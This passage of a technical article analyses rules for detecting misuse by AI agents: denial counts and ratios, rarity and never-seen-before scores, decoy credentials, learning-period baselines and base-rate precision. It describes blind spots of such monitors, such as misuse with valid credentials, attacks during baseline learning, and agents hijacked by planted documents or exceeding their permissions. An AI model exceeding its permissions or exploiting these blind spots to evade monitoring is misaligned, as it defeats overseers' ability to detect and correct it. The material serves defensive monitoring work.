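Anthropic uses a similar limit with a milder consequence. In the Claude Code mode its article describes, a model reviews the agent's riskier actions before they run. After three consecutive denials or 20 in total, the session stops and a person takes over, or the process ends if nobody is available. When an action is blocked, the agent also receives the reason, so it can look for a safer way to continue.

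These denials come from a reviewing model rather than an access policy, but they show that harmless work gets refused too. In a test on 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's employees, the reviewer blocked 0.4% of harmless actions. The busiest 1% of Zhu and colleagues' sessions reached 1,438 calls, and a session of that length would average about six false blocks at this rate, well below the limit of 20. The limit of three in a row is easier to reach by accident, since an agent may repeat an action that was wrongly blocked.

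Even at a denial rate of 0.4%, the KavachOS sample code would permanently revoke about seven harmless agents a day in the fleet of 500 from the earlier examples. An agent making 40 calls an hour would reach three denials in only about 0.06% of hours, but the fleet runs for 12,000 agent-hours a day. Temporarily suspending the agent or alerting a person would be a more sensible response to three denials.

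### Ratios based on a handful of calls

Ratio rules are unreliable when an agent has made only a few calls. Suppose again that 5% of an agent's calls normally end in denial. In a window of five calls, the ratio exceeds 20% if at least two are denied. The probability of this by chance is 1 − 0.95^5 − 5 × 0.05 × 0.95^4, or about 2.3%. If 4,000 of the fleet's 12,000 daily agent-hours contained five calls each, those hours alone would produce about 90 false alerts a day.

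| Calls in the window | Denials needed to exceed 20% | Chance of a false alert |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 18.5% |
| 5 | 2 | 2.3% |
| 9 | 2 | 7.1% |
| 10 | 3 | 1.2% |
| 20 | 5 | 0.26% |
| 24 | 5 | 0.60% |
| 50 | 11 | 0.003% |

The chance of passing a 20% denial rate falls unevenly as the number of calls grows, because denials come in whole numbers. Nine calls are more likely to pass 20% than five, since two denials are enough in both cases and nine calls offer more opportunities for them.

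The KavachOS sample code for comparing agents includes any agent that has made at least one call, so an agent whose only call was denied has a denial rate of 100%. The code also reads at most 5,000 log entries. The fleet of 500 agents makes 480,000 calls a day, but if the 5,000 entries were spread evenly, each agent's denial rate would be based on only about ten of them.

One remedy is to apply the rule only to windows with at least 20 calls, which keeps the chance of a false alert in any window to at most about 0.6%. But the rule would then miss an agent that made ten calls and had every one denied.

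Requiring a minimum number of denials avoids this. If the rule requires at least five denials as well as a ratio above 20%, the worst case is still about 0.6%, at 24 calls. Five denials in an agent's first five calls would trigger the rule, but this would happen by chance only about three times in ten million.

A confidence bound accounts for sample size more gradually. The rule estimates the lowest underlying denial rate that is reasonably consistent with the data, and raises an alert only if this lower bound, rather than the observed ratio, is above 20%. Two denials in five calls give a one-sided 95% lower bound of about 7.6%, which doesn't trigger an alert. An alert would require at least four denials in five calls, or eight in 20. If the normal denial rate is 5%, this rule would raise a false alert on a set of five calls about 0.003% of the time, compared with 2.3% for the simple ratio.

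The confidence bound also makes the rule miss more misuse. If a hijacked agent makes 20 calls with a true denial rate of 30%, the simple ratio rule, which needs five denials, would catch it about 76% of the time. The version with a confidence bound needs eight denials and would catch it about 23% of the time. A minimum of five denials is probably the better choice for a team that can handle some false alerts, and it is easier to explain to investigators.

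All these figures hold only if one denial does not make another more likely. An agent that repeats a refused request can turn one denial into ten, so harmless windows will exceed 20% more often than the table shows. Counting each combination of tool, resource and arguments once per window would remove most of these repeats.

### Harmless failures and the fields that identify them

Most of the harmless causes leave a recognisable pattern, provided the log has the right fields.

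| Harmless cause | Usual pattern | Fields to check |
|---|---|---|
| First connection | One 401, then a new token and a success on the same resource | Whether the request carried a token, time, outcome |
| Expired token | A 401 after a long series of successes, then a renewed token | Credential identifier, expiry time |
| Retry loop | The same request and the same refusal over and over | Tool, resource, hash of the arguments |
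| Agent learning its permissions | One 403 for an action, then a request for more access | Reason for refusal, missing permission, record of approval |
| Changed permissions | Several agents lose access to one resource at once | Resource, agent, history of policy changes |

Failures caused by expired tokens are probably the easiest to rule out as misuse. They start when the token expires, and the agent resumes the same work once it has a new one. If the agent instead continues with a credential that belongs to another agent or task, its activity is worth investigating.

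The Model Context Protocol advises software to retry a denied request no more than a few times after obtaining new authorization, then treat the refusal as permanent. It also recommends tracking these attempts for each resource and operation.

An agent learning its permissions is harder to distinguish from misuse. WunderGraph's *MCP Scope Step-Up Authorization* describes a test in which a client begins with permission only to read employee records. The reads succeed, but its first attempt to change a record should return a 403 error that names the missing permission, so that the client can request it. A company that gives its agents minimal permissions at first will probably see more of these intended denials, so a high denial rate may be a sign of careful access control.

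A record of the user's approval helps to separate a legitimate request for more access from misuse, but it is not proof. Anthropic reports that users approved 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts before its new mode was introduced, and that people stopped paying close attention to what they were approving. A hijacked agent that asks for more access may well get it, so the investigator needs to check whether the extra permission fits the original task.

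### Valid credentials leave no failures

All the rules in this section depend on a service refusing a request. If an agent has a valid token and enough permission, every call succeeds, so the count, ratio and run of failures all stay at zero whatever the agent does.

WorkOS, a company that sells login software, gives the example of an agent that calls a tool named "delete_production_database". The user granted administrator access three hours earlier, when connecting the server. The token is valid and has sufficient permissions, so the request goes ahead and the log records a success. Lowering the alert threshold for failed requests would not catch this call, because it produces no failure.

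This affects all four sources of misuse. Even an outsider with a stolen token may request only what the token allows. Exposed credentials also played a part in the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, described later.

A failure rule therefore misses more misuse when agents have broader access. If invoice-07 had been able to open every folder in the company, its search for salary data would have produced no denials. Because its access was limited to finance files and one mailbox, the search produced two. Narrow permissions limit the damage an agent can do and also cause more misuse to show up as denied requests. To catch misuse within an agent's permissions, a detector has to check which resources the agent opened and whether it normally uses them.

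## Access to resources an agent does not normally use

An agent's access to a resource could count as unusual if its permissions don't list the resource, if it has never used the resource before, if it has used it only rarely, or if similar agents don't use it. Each of these definitions leads to a different rule.

| Meaning of "unusual" | The rule raises an alert if | A harmless access that triggers it |
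|---|---|---|
| Outside the agent's written permissions | The resource is not on the agent's permission list, even if the call succeeded | A shared folder that everyone can open but nobody listed |
| Never used by the agent before | The agent's history contains no access to the resource | An invoice that arrived today |
| Rarely used by the agent | The resource's rarity score reaches a threshold | A tax ledger that the agent opens once a year |
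| Unused by similar agents | No other agent in the group has used the resource in the past 30 days | A file that only this agent's user works with |

The successful read of the personnel archive in the invented log would probably trigger all four.

### Permissions, rarity and similar agents

The permission rule flags any call to a resource that isn't on the agent's list of permitted resources. It needs an accurate list but no record of the agent's past activity. Unlike a count of denials, it detects calls that succeed, which matters when a service allows more than the list does. Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026) reports a survey in which 53% of organisations had seen agents exceed their intended permissions. Zenity, which sells security software for agents, commissioned the survey. The rule can't detect misuse of resources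 on the list, so it is of little use if the list is very broad.

History helps with resources that an agent may use but usually doesn't. Microsoft describes its unfamiliar-resource detection as covering resources that an agent "doesn't usually access", which could mean never or only rarely. A rarity score handles both. If c of an agent's n past accesses went to resource r, the score is the negative logarithm of that frequency:

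s(r) = −log10(c / n)

Each extra point means an agent has opened the resource a tenth as often. If the agent has made 10,000 past accesses, a resource it opened 1,000 times scores 1, and a resource it opened once scores 4.

A new resource has a frequency of zero, which would give it an infinite score. A common remedy is to add one to every count, so that s(r) = −log10((c + 1) / (n + K + 1)), where K is the number of different resources in the history and the last 1 is the count given to unseen resources. If K is 200, a new resource scores about 4.0, one used once scores 3.7 and one used twice scores 3.5. A threshold of 3.5 therefore flags any resource the agent has used at most twice.

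Rarity alone can mislead, because many legitimate resources are rarely used. *Facade* (Kantchelian, Neo and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that Google has used since 2018 to look for employees who abuse their access. The system learns to rank each access by its "lift", which is how much more often the access occurs in a given context than it would by chance. For agents, a simple version is the resource's share of accesses by similar agents, divided by its share of accesses across the whole fleet.

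Suppose the salary database and an old supplier ledger each receive 0.01% of the invoice agents' accesses, but the database receives 1% of the whole fleet's accesses and the ledger only 0.002%. Dividing the invoice agents' share by the fleet's share gives a lift of 0.01 for the database and 5 for the ledger. A rule that alerts on lift below 0.1 would flag the database but not the ledger.

Google tested Facade by asking 15 employees to spend two weeks looking for sensitive information outside their normal work. Investigators then matched 980 logged events to these simulated attacks. Analysts would have found the first of these events by checking the highest-scoring 3 in every million events, which is the basis for Facade's headline false-positive rate of 0.0003%. If they had checked the highest-scoring 10 in every million, they would have found four of the 980.

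Such low recall can be acceptable because finding one event starts an investigation that may uncover the rest. Facade can also combine a person's events over a week. With this method, ten checks a day found three or four of the 15 attackers in a company of more than 100,000 employees.

Kantchelian and colleagues say that Facade's way of describing people does not work for AI agents. Facade identifies a person's peers from meetings, code reviews and reporting lines, which agents lack. *Peer-group Behaviour Analytics of Windows Authentications Events Using Hierarchical Bayesian Modelling* (2022) notes that security teams usually take peer groups from staff records, and evaluates five ways to group users by their behaviour instead. Grouping by behaviour could also work for agents.

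Facade also discards suspicious events when several people with similar colleagues do much the same thing at about the same time, since they probably share a business reason. For requests to internal web services, this cut the lowest false-positive rates by a factor of more than 20. The method assumes that compromising several people is much harder than compromising one, which doesn't hold for agents because one planted document can redirect every agent that reads it. Merging such alerts into one would be safer than discarding them.

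### Predicting the false alarms of a never-used-before rule

A team can estimate how often a never-used-before rule will trigger before switching it on. The method is the Good-Turing estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited partly to Alan Turing. If N₁ is the number of resources that appear exactly once in a history of n accesses, then:

chance that the next access is to a new resource ≈ N₁ / n

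The reason is that an access whose resource appears nowhere else in the history would have looked new to someone who knew only the other accesses. Leaving out each of the n accesses in turn gives N₁ that would have looked new.

An agent in the invented fleet makes 960 calls a day, so it takes between ten and eleven days to make 10,000 accesses. If 50 resources appear exactly once in that history, about 0.5% of the agent's next accesses will be to resources it has not used before, or about five alerts a day. If all 500 agents have similar histories, the fleet's 480,000 daily calls will produce about 2,400 alerts.

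The same method predicts the alert rate for the rarity rule. A threshold of 3.5 flags resources used at most twice before, so the predicted rate is the share of past accesses that went to resources seen at most three times. Suppose that in 10,000 past accesses, 50 resources appear once, 25 appear twice and 15 appear three times. The rate is (50 + 50 + 45) / 10,000, or 1.45%, which would mean almost 7,000 alerts a day.

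If accesses are independent, the estimate is fairly accurate. With the counts above, its typical error is about 0.1 percentage points, or one alert a day for one agent. The error can be larger when the history has far more resources that appear only once. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) shows that the estimate's worst-case average squared error is about 0.61 / n for n accesses. With 10,000 accesses, that is a typical error of 0.8 percentage points, which is more than the 0.5% estimate.

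Dependence between accesses is a bigger problem. Suppose an agent reads each new invoice five times in a row and never returns to it. No invoice appears exactly once, so the formula predicts no alerts, even though one call in five opens a new invoice. *Just Wing It* (Pananjady, Muthukumar and Thangaraj, 2024) shows that when a sequence tends to stay on the same item, the error may never disappear, however long the history.

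Their remedy is to ignore neighbouring accesses when checking whether a resource appears elsewhere in the history. A simpler approach for agents is to count each resource once per session and apply the original formula. The result is the share of session-resource pairs that will be new. Multiplying it by the expected number of pairs, rather than calls, gives the expected number of new pairs.

Like any baseline, the estimate also assumes that future work will resemble past work.

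New access can be common in human login records. *Graph link prediction in computer networks using Poisson matrix factorisation* (2020) uses data from Los Alamos National Laboratory, with 56 days of history followed by a 26-day test period. Of the 76,240 distinct pairs of user and destination machine in the test period, 11,418 were new. A rule that flagged each new pair would have raised about 440 alerts a day for roughly 12,000 users. A security team was staging attacks at the time, so a few of those alerts might have been useful. The resources were whole machines, and a rule that treated every file as a separate resource would probably have raised many more alerts.

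### Grouping, sensitivity and decoys

Few teams could investigate 2,400 alerts a day. A team can reduce them by grouping resources, for example by treating all the files in a folder as one resource. If 40 of the 50 resources seen once are invoices in folders that the agent already uses, only ten still count as seen once. The predicted rate falls to 0.1%, or 480 alerts a day. But the rule then misses an unusual file in a familiar folder, such as a salary list that someone saved among the invoices.

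To reduce the number of events, Facade also ignores resources that more than 2,000 people open in a day and the first time anyone opens a resource, when there is no history to compare. The second exclusion would remove most alerts about newly arrived invoices, but an operator who adopts it should probably still check the first opening of any file in a folder that holds sensitive data.

A rule can also multiply the rarity score by a weight for the resource's sensitivity. Suppose ordinary files have a weight of 1, personnel records 2 and credentials 3, and the alert threshold is 8. A new resource would score about 4 if it is an ordinary file, 8 if it is a personnel record and 12 if it is a credential, so only the last two would raise an alert.

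If one of the 50 resources seen once is sensitive, first-time accesses will produce about 48 alerts a day. Sensitive files that an agent has opened before but rarely uses will add a few more. This estimate depends on a single file, so pooling the histories of many agents would make it more reliable. The sensitivity labels also have to be correct, because a personnel archive in a shared folder counts as an ordinary file if nobody has marked it as sensitive.

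Decoy credentials let a defender detect misuse without defining normal use. The defender plants a fake password or access key that no task requires and watches for any attempt to use it. The idea is older than AI agents. *PHANTOM* (2026) traces the concept to Lance Spitzner, whose categories of decoy also included fake accounts, files and database records. It describes Juels and Rivest's "honeywords", decoy passwords that reveal the theft of a password database when someone tries to use them.

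Decoys can still cause false alarms with agents. A coding agent may read a decoy while searching every file in a project for a word. If that happens once in 100,000 calls, the fleet will produce about five alerts a day. An attempt to log in with the decoy is much stronger evidence of misuse, because a harmless search gives the agent no reason to try it. The log should therefore distinguish between reading a decoy and using it.

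The chance that a decoy catches an intruder depends on how many real credentials are nearby. *Caught in the Act(ivation)* (2026) considers an intruder who cannot tell m real credentials from k decoys and picks one at random. The chance of picking a decoy is k / (m + k), so with two decoys and eight real credentials it is 20%. If the intruder tries three of the ten, the chance of picking at least one decoy rises to 53%. These figures assume the decoys look real. If the surroundings make it obvious which credential works, the chance can fall close to zero.

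| Rule | Share of calls flagged | Alerts a day | Misuse it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| First use of any file | 0.5% | 2,400 | Misuse of familiar files |
| First use of any folder | 0.1% | 480 | An unusual file in a familiar folder |
| First use of a sensitive file | 0.01% | 48 | Sensitive data with no label |
| Reading a decoy | 0.001% | 5 | Any misuse that does not touch a decoy |
| Logging in with a decoy | Close to 0 | Close to 0 | Any misuse that does not use a decoy |

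Decoys cause few false alarms, but there is little evidence of how much they add to defences against agents. *Optional Traps* (2026) notes that few studies compare systems with decoys against equally well-protected systems without them. Its experiments use ordinary fake assets, not hidden instructions aimed at the intruding agent, so the defence does not depend on how a particular model responds to them.

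### New agents and the learning period

A new agent has no history, so a rule that flags any resource the agent hasn't used before would flag the first use of everything. NabaOS's *Anomaly Detection*, the documentation for a system that runs agents, describes a common solution. For the first 24 hours, the detector records the agent's file paths, network domains and tools without raising alerts. After that, the first use of a sensitive credential file raises a high-severity alert, a new domain raises a medium-severity alert, and a new tool or ordinary document raises a low-severity alert.

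NabaOS uses a 24-hour learning period because most agents follow daily patterns. But one day doesn't cover weekly reports or month-end closing, and the documentation warns of false positives for the first few days afterwards. The Good-Turing estimate can show whether the learning period was long enough. If an agent makes 960 calls on its first day and 48 resources appear exactly once, N₁ / n is 48 / 960, so about 5% of the next day's calls will be to something new. At the same call volume, that means about 48 alerts from one agent. A team that can accept only five alerts a day would do better to continue learning until N₁ / n falls to about 0.5%.

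A longer learning period also makes it more likely that the baseline will include misuse. If someone hijacks the agent on its first day and uses it to read a private key, the detector adds that key to its list of known files. NabaOS states that its detector misses attacks that occur during learning.

The problem continues after the first day, because using a new resource automatically adds it to the known list. The first read of a private key raises an alert, but later reads do not, even if nobody has looked at the first alert. Requiring a person's approval before adding sensitive resources to the list would be safer. Moving-average thresholds for call volume have the same weakness, which *From Noise to Signal* (2026) calls "baseline normalisation".

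The design of a baseline determines how much misuse it can contain and still detect attacks. Kantchelian and colleagues added simulated attacks to Facade's training data and labelled them as normal. With up to four copies of each attack event, analysts could still find some of the attacks by checking 1 event in 100,000. With 16 copies they had to check 1 in 10,000, and with 256 copies Facade did worse than random selection. Facade learns from about ten billion events across a whole company, so a few bad ones make little difference. With a list of known files, however, a single access is enough to make a file count as normal.

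As with call limits, a new agent's baseline can come from its group, in this case the list of resources that similar agents already use. *Bayesian Models Applied to Cyber Security Anomaly Detection Problems* (2020) describes the same approach for new computer users. A new kind of agent has no such group, and trained detectors have similar difficulty with tools absent from their training data.

Some rules need no baseline of an agent's normal activity. Google Cloud's *Agent Platform Threat Detection overview* includes rules that trigger when an agent's environment runs a command to search for private keys, passwords or Google Cloud credentials. These searches are suspicious for most agents, even new ones with no activity history. A deployment agent that has to find its own credential file could still cause a false alarm, and the overview gives no error rates.

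Google assigns low severity by default when an agent fetches a service account token from a metadata server, which is a routine way for cloud software to get its credentials. When an agent's identity looks up its own roles and permissions, the severity is low if the agent was authorized to do so and high if it was not. The process that monitors commands can take up to a minute to start, so a very short-lived agent might finish before monitoring begins.

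In November 2026, Abnormal AI, which sells behavioural security software, published a survey in which 46% of respondents said they were not at all effective at establishing what is normal for AI agents. About two in five rated their organisations very or extremely effective, according to Help Net Security's *Security teams want to spot unusual AI agent behavior*. IT Brew's *Security professionals have a hard time defining ‘normal’ agent behavior* reports that the survey covered 525 security professionals at organisations with more than 1,000 employees.

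The survey measures confidence rather than performance, and its sponsor benefits if companies think they need help. Some answers are also hard to reconcile. About 72% of respondents said they were better prepared to detect unusual behaviour by non-human accounts than by people, yet only about half kept baselines for agents, compared with 76% for user sign-ins. Patricia Titus, a security executive at Abnormal AI, told IT Brew that companies often lack a good inventory of their agents. She recommends giving each agent an owner responsible for defining its normal behaviour. That seems sensible whatever the exact percentages, because a team can't build a baseline for an agent it doesn't know about.

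### When normal depends on the task

Even a complete history of an agent's activity may not show whether an access is normal. Suppose Ortiz asks invoice-07 to check whether the company has paid any contractor through both payroll and invoices. The agent then needs to read salary records, even if it has never opened them before. If it opens the same records the next night while processing ordinary invoices, the access is alarming. But a rule that flags only resources the agent has never used before would flag the first session and not the second, because the agent has already opened the records once.

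A rule can distinguish these two sessions only if the log records the task, or at least a category such as "invoice processing" or "payroll check".

With that field, a team could keep a separate baseline for each agent and task. This would catch the second night's access, since salary records are new to ordinary invoice processing. But each baseline would have less data. If the agent's 10,000 accesses cover 20 kinds of task, a file it used once for each of several tasks now counts as rare in each. Suppose 200 task-resource pairs were seen exactly once, compared with 50 resources before. The predicted false-alarm rate would rise to 2%, or 9,600 alerts a day across the fleet. Separate task baselines are therefore probably worth keeping only for sensitive resources or a few broad kinds of task.

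Another approach is to compare each call directly with the user's request. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) describes a system that considers the stated objective, the agent's earlier calls and its plan. It can check, for instance, whether the recipient of a message appears in the objective. The system treats the details of the call as untrusted, because the agent may have copied an attacker's text into them. A plain rule that made the same check by searching for names would raise false alarms whenever the agent legitimately needed something the user hadn't mentioned.

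Some accesses are suspicious whatever the agent's task. No task requires accessing a decoy credential, and very few require searching for other people's private keys, so rules that flag either one should apply to every session. Judging access to ordinary business data takes more context.

Checking access against the task mainly detects hijacked agents and agents that exceed their instructions. If a user asks for the salaries in order to misuse them, the access matches the task, so the check does not flag it. A rule can catch this only by comparing the request with what the same user, or colleagues in the same role, normally ask agents to do. Similarly, Facade cannot detect an employee who misuses files directly relevant to their work.

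## False alarms, missed cases and the rarity of misuse

The alert counts in earlier sections are based on the assumption that nearly all agent activity is harmless. If that is true, most of a rule's alerts can be false even when the rule is rarely wrong, because it checks far more harmless sessions than sessions involving misuse.

### Calculating precision from prevalence

Let π be the prevalence of misuse, r the detector's recall and f its false-positive rate. A share π × r of all sessions is misuse that the detector flags, and a share (1 − π) × f is harmless activity that it also flags. Precision is the first share divided by the total:

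precision = π × r / (π × r + (1 − π) × f)

This is an application of Bayes' rule, a formula for updating a probability in light of new evidence, in this case an alert.

Suppose a company runs 10,000 agent sessions a day, of which five are misuse, and its detector has a recall of 80% and a false-positive rate of 1%. The detector flags four of the five misuse sessions and about 100 of the 9,995 harmless ones. Precision is 4/104, or 3.8%, so an investigator reads about 26 alerts for every misuse session caught.

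Better recall barely improves precision, which would still be only 4.8% if the detector caught all five cases. For half the alerts to be real when the detector catches four cases, it can raise only four false alerts a day, which requires a false-positive rate of 4/9,995, or about 0.04%.

| False-positive rate | False alerts a day | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 3.8% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 29% |
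| 0.04% | 4 | 50% |
| 0.01% | 1 | 80% |

An alert with 3.8% precision is still informative, since it raises the probability of misuse from 0.05% to 3.8%. But precision will be much higher in a test where misuse is more common. At a prevalence of 2%, as in the test of a trained detector described later, the same recall and 1% false-positive rate would give a precision of 62%.

### Axelsson's base-rate argument

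Stefan Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), applied this reasoning to computer break-ins. The base-rate fallacy is the common mistake of ignoring how rare something is when interpreting a test for it. His argument has four premises:

1. A small installation, with a few dozen computers and users, produces about 1,000,000 audit records a day.
2. It experiences about two attempted intrusions a day, and each affects about ten records. If ten records make one event, two events in 100,000 are intrusions.
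3. One security officer, who probably has other duties, can respond to only a small number of alarms.
4. The officer will start to ignore alarms if about half of them are false.

A detector that caught every intrusion would still need a false-positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 events for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At the same rate, 58% of alarms would be real if the detector caught 70% of intrusions. At a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000, the officer would get about 100 false alarms a day and at most two real ones. Axelsson concluded that an intrusion detector is limited more by its ability to avoid false alarms than by its ability to recognise intrusions.

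He then compared this requirement with published test results. Several detectors had false-positive rates between ten and 1,000 times too high, including every detector in his results that looked for departures from normal. Some that looked for known attack patterns came close to meeting the requirement, but he doubted that the tests represented real networks.

Axelsson's mathematics is sound, but some of his premises are guesses. He had no measurements of how often intrusions occurred. He also found no experiments on how many false alarms security staff would tolerate, so he relied on research into operators of power stations, paper mills and ships, which suggested that people would lose faith in an alarm well before half its warnings were false.

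### Do the premises hold for agents?

There seems to be no reliable public figure for the prevalence of agent misuse. The Cloud Security Alliance survey counted organisations that had seen agents exceed their permissions, and one such session in a year would be enough for an organisation to be counted. Snowflake's 21 confirmed cases in 610 flagged sessions, discussed later, give a precision of 3.4% but don't measure misuse in unflagged sessions.

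Prevalence also depends on what counts as misuse. If a company counts every small overstep by an agent, perhaps 1% of sessions would involve misuse, and the detector in the example would have a precision of 45%. Misuse may come in bursts. If a planted document hijacked 200 of the 10,000 sessions in one day, prevalence that day would be 2%, and most alerts would be real.

Axelsson expected the problem to get worse because faster computers would produce more audit data without a matching rise in intrusions. With agents, however, misuse could grow along with the logs, because each session that reads outside content is another opportunity for hijacking.

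The choice of unit also matters, and Axelsson admitted partly avoiding the question. A session is a sensible unit for agents because it covers one task, and an investigator usually needs the surrounding calls to interpret any one call. In *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security*, King, Zhang and colleagues (2026) staged attacks on agents and labelled whole sessions because individual low-level events did not have well-defined labels.

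But sessions vary in length. If a rule has a 0.01% chance of a false alert on each call, a session of 100 calls has about a 1% chance of at least one. For the busiest 1% of sessions in Zhu and colleagues' data, the chance would be at least 13%. Some misuse also doesn't fit into a session, such as direct use of a stolen token or a job split among many agents.

The required false-positive rate looks much stricter when it is measured per call instead of per session. Suppose the 10,000 sessions contain 480,000 calls and a rule checks each call separately. To keep false alerts to four a day, the rule can falsely flag only one call in 120,000, which is close to Axelsson's figure. The investigator's workload is the same as with a false-positive rate of 0.04% per session.

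### Filters and automatic checks

The easiest assumption to change is that a person must read every alarm. In the example, a fast rule reduces 10,000 sessions to 104, and a slower check can examine those. It might look up whether an expired token explains the authentication failures, or ask a language model to read the session. Suppose this check keeps 90% of the real cases and 5% of the false ones. About 3.6 real alerts and five false ones would remain, raising precision from 3.8% to 42%, and a person would read fewer than nine alerts a day.

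The second check lowers recall from 80% to 72%. The calculation also assumes that this check filters out most of the rule's false alerts. If a legitimate but unusual task triggers both the rule and the check, more false alerts will get through.

Some evidence suggests that second checks work in ordinary corporate security. Roelofs (2024) tested a model that combined weak signals from many alerts at a company with more than 50,000 employees. The model detected all 592 known attacks with only two false positives, though it may also have missed attacks that nobody had identified.

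Automation alone may not remove enough alerts. In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues studied the security team at the US National Center for Supercomputing Applications. Between December 2020 and July 2022, the team's system handled 44.9% of 14.4 million network alerts automatically, for example by blocking the source address. That still left about 13,800 alerts a day for a team of nine.

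Analysts can also rank alerts and read from the top until time runs out. Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*, tested such ranking on eight sets of security alerts, one from a real company and the rest from test environments. They scored each alert by its severity and by the number, variety, rarity and regularity of related alerts. The average AUROC was 0.92, compared with 0.72 for ranking by severity alone.

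Even a ranking with an AUROC of 0.92 can leave an analyst many false alerts to read. The company's data contained 15,060 alerts from six rules in one week, including those from a simulated attack. If a ranking of that many alerts had an AUROC of 0.92, about 1,200 false alerts would rank above a randomly chosen real one on average. But an attack often raises several alerts, and the analyst needs to find only one of them.

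*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* treats the base-rate problem as a decision about when to respond. Acting on every signal is expensive and ignoring all of them makes the detector useless, so the paper proposes waiting-time policies as a compromise. For example, a team monitoring agents might hold a minor alert until the same agent triggers another.

### Choosing a threshold by cost

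Whether 3.8% precision is acceptable depends on the cost of each kind of mistake. Let M be the average cost of missing a case and F the cost of investigating a false alert. If a session has probability p of being misuse, ignoring it costs p × M on average, while raising an alert wastes (1 − p) × F. The alert is worthwhile if:

p > F / (F + M)

Prevalence affects p through Bayes' rule, since the same evidence gives a lower probability when misuse is rarer.

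Suppose a false alert takes half an hour to investigate and costs $25, and a missed case costs $10,000 on average. An alert is then worthwhile if the chance of misuse is above 0.25%, or about one in 400. With five misuse cases in 10,000 sessions, the company might have three possible thresholds:

| Threshold | Recall | False-positive rate | Missed cases a day | False alerts a day | Daily cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
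| Low | 90% | 5% | 0.5 | 500 | $17,500 |
| Middle | 80% | 1% | 1 | 100 | $12,500 |
| High | 60% | 0.1% | 2 | 10 | $20,250 |

The middle threshold costs the least. Compared with the high threshold, it adds one real alert and 90 false ones, so 1.1% of the extra alerts are real, well above the 0.25% needed to justify them. Moving from the middle threshold to the low one would add half a real alert and 400 false ones a day, so only about 0.12% of the extra alerts would be real, which is below the 0.25% needed.

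The cost of a miss is hard to estimate, but a rough figure may be enough, because the middle threshold is the cheapest of the three if a miss costs between about $2,250 and $20,000. Which threshold is cheapest can also depend on the prevalence of misuse. If only one session a day were misuse, the high threshold would cost $4,250 a day and the middle one $4,500.

These figures assume somebody investigates every alert. The middle threshold creates about 52 hours of work a day. Two analysts working eight hours each could investigate only 32 of the 104 alerts, and if they chose at random, they would find about 1.2 of the five misuse cases on average. With the high threshold, they could investigate all 13 alerts and would find three cases. A team this small should therefore choose the high threshold or add a second check.

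*AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) calls the share of alerts that nobody makes a decision on the "uninvestigated rate". This rate would be 69% for the two analysts with the middle threshold. A company that reports its detector's recall without this rate may greatly overstate how much misuse it finds.

### How analysts experience false alarms

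Axelsson was concerned that people would stop taking alarms seriously, an effect the calculation above leaves out. In the 2013 breach at the retailer Target, a detector identified the malware and one security team passed the alarm to another, which ignored it. Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) use this case to introduce *99% False Positives*, their paper on security operations centres (SOCs), the teams that monitor an organisation's security alerts.

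"99% False Positives" reports a survey of 20 practitioners and interviews with 21 from seven security operations centers, five of them in the UK. In the survey, 14 people agreed that their tools frequently produced false positives and two disagreed. Twelve agreed that most intrusion detectors produced an overwhelming number of alerts, and four disagreed. The 99% in the title is one lead analyst's description of their own alarms, and the researchers did not measure it. Survey participants' estimates varied widely. One said that one in 100 investigated alerts was a real threat, while another said 50 in 200.

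Many of these false positives were what analysts called benign triggers, which are much like Microsoft's "benign true positives". One company apparently sold a piece of furniture called a "drop table", which is also a database command, so every sale set off an alarm for a database attack. Benign triggers may explain why SOC staff whom Kokulu and colleagues had interviewed earlier did not consider false positives a major problem. Analysts may not blame the tool for these alarms, but they still have to investigate them.

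Yang and colleagues measured the same problem in the 14.4 million alerts from the supercomputing centre. They classified at least 49% as benign triggers and 27% as failed attacks, and could not explain 24%. Only 1,114 alerts, or about 0.01%, came from successful attacks, and 1,101 of those came from a single break-in through a badly configured database. These figures come from one research centre with an unusually open network, so companies may see a different mix.

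A real alert can also go unanswered for hours, as happened in the break-in. The first alert came at 03:44, after the attacker had already got in, and an analyst noticed the incident and cut off the server at 07:11. The server raised 1,100 alerts during the attack, while machines averaged 0.14 over four hours.

Rarity seems to make people worse at finding threats. *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) describes an earlier experiment by Dutt and colleagues in which participants judged simulated alarms. One group trained on a set where 52% of alarms were real, and the other on a set where 12% were. Both groups then judged a set where 32% were real. The group trained on more frequent threats found more of the real ones and mistook fewer false alarms for threats. Real threats were far rarer among the supercomputing centre's alerts than in either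 training set.

Analysts make mistakes when they review alerts. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) showed 12 SOC employees real alarms from their own workplace. The employees judged 83% of the alarms correctly but could rarely justify their judgments correctly. If analysts were 83% accurate on both real and false alerts, they would confirm about 3.3 of the four real alerts in the original example and wrongly confirm 17 of the 100 false ones. A company that assumes its analysts' verdicts are always correct will therefore miscalculate its detector's precision.

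*Ruling the Unruly* (2025), a study of network detection rules in a security operations center, found that rules caused significantly more work if they did not limit repeated alerts or did not separate successful attempts from failed ones. Very general rules also caused more work, although people write them that way to catch more attacks.

### Estimating what the detector missed

A team can measure precision by investigating its alerts, but it usually does not know the false-negative rate because nobody reviews the sessions without alerts. Knowing the share of those sessions that are harmless helps little. In the original example, 99.99% of unflagged sessions are harmless, but the share would be 99.95% even if the detector never raised an alert.

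The most direct way to look for missed cases is to pick unflagged sessions at random and investigate them as if they had raised alerts. If a share q of unflagged sessions is misuse, the chance of finding none in n sessions is (1 − q)^n. Setting this to 5% gives n ≈ 3/q, so if about 3/q sessions are checked and all are clean, the team can conclude with 95% confidence that the share is below q.

| Maximum share of misuse to establish | Sample needed if it contains no misuse |
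|---|---|
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

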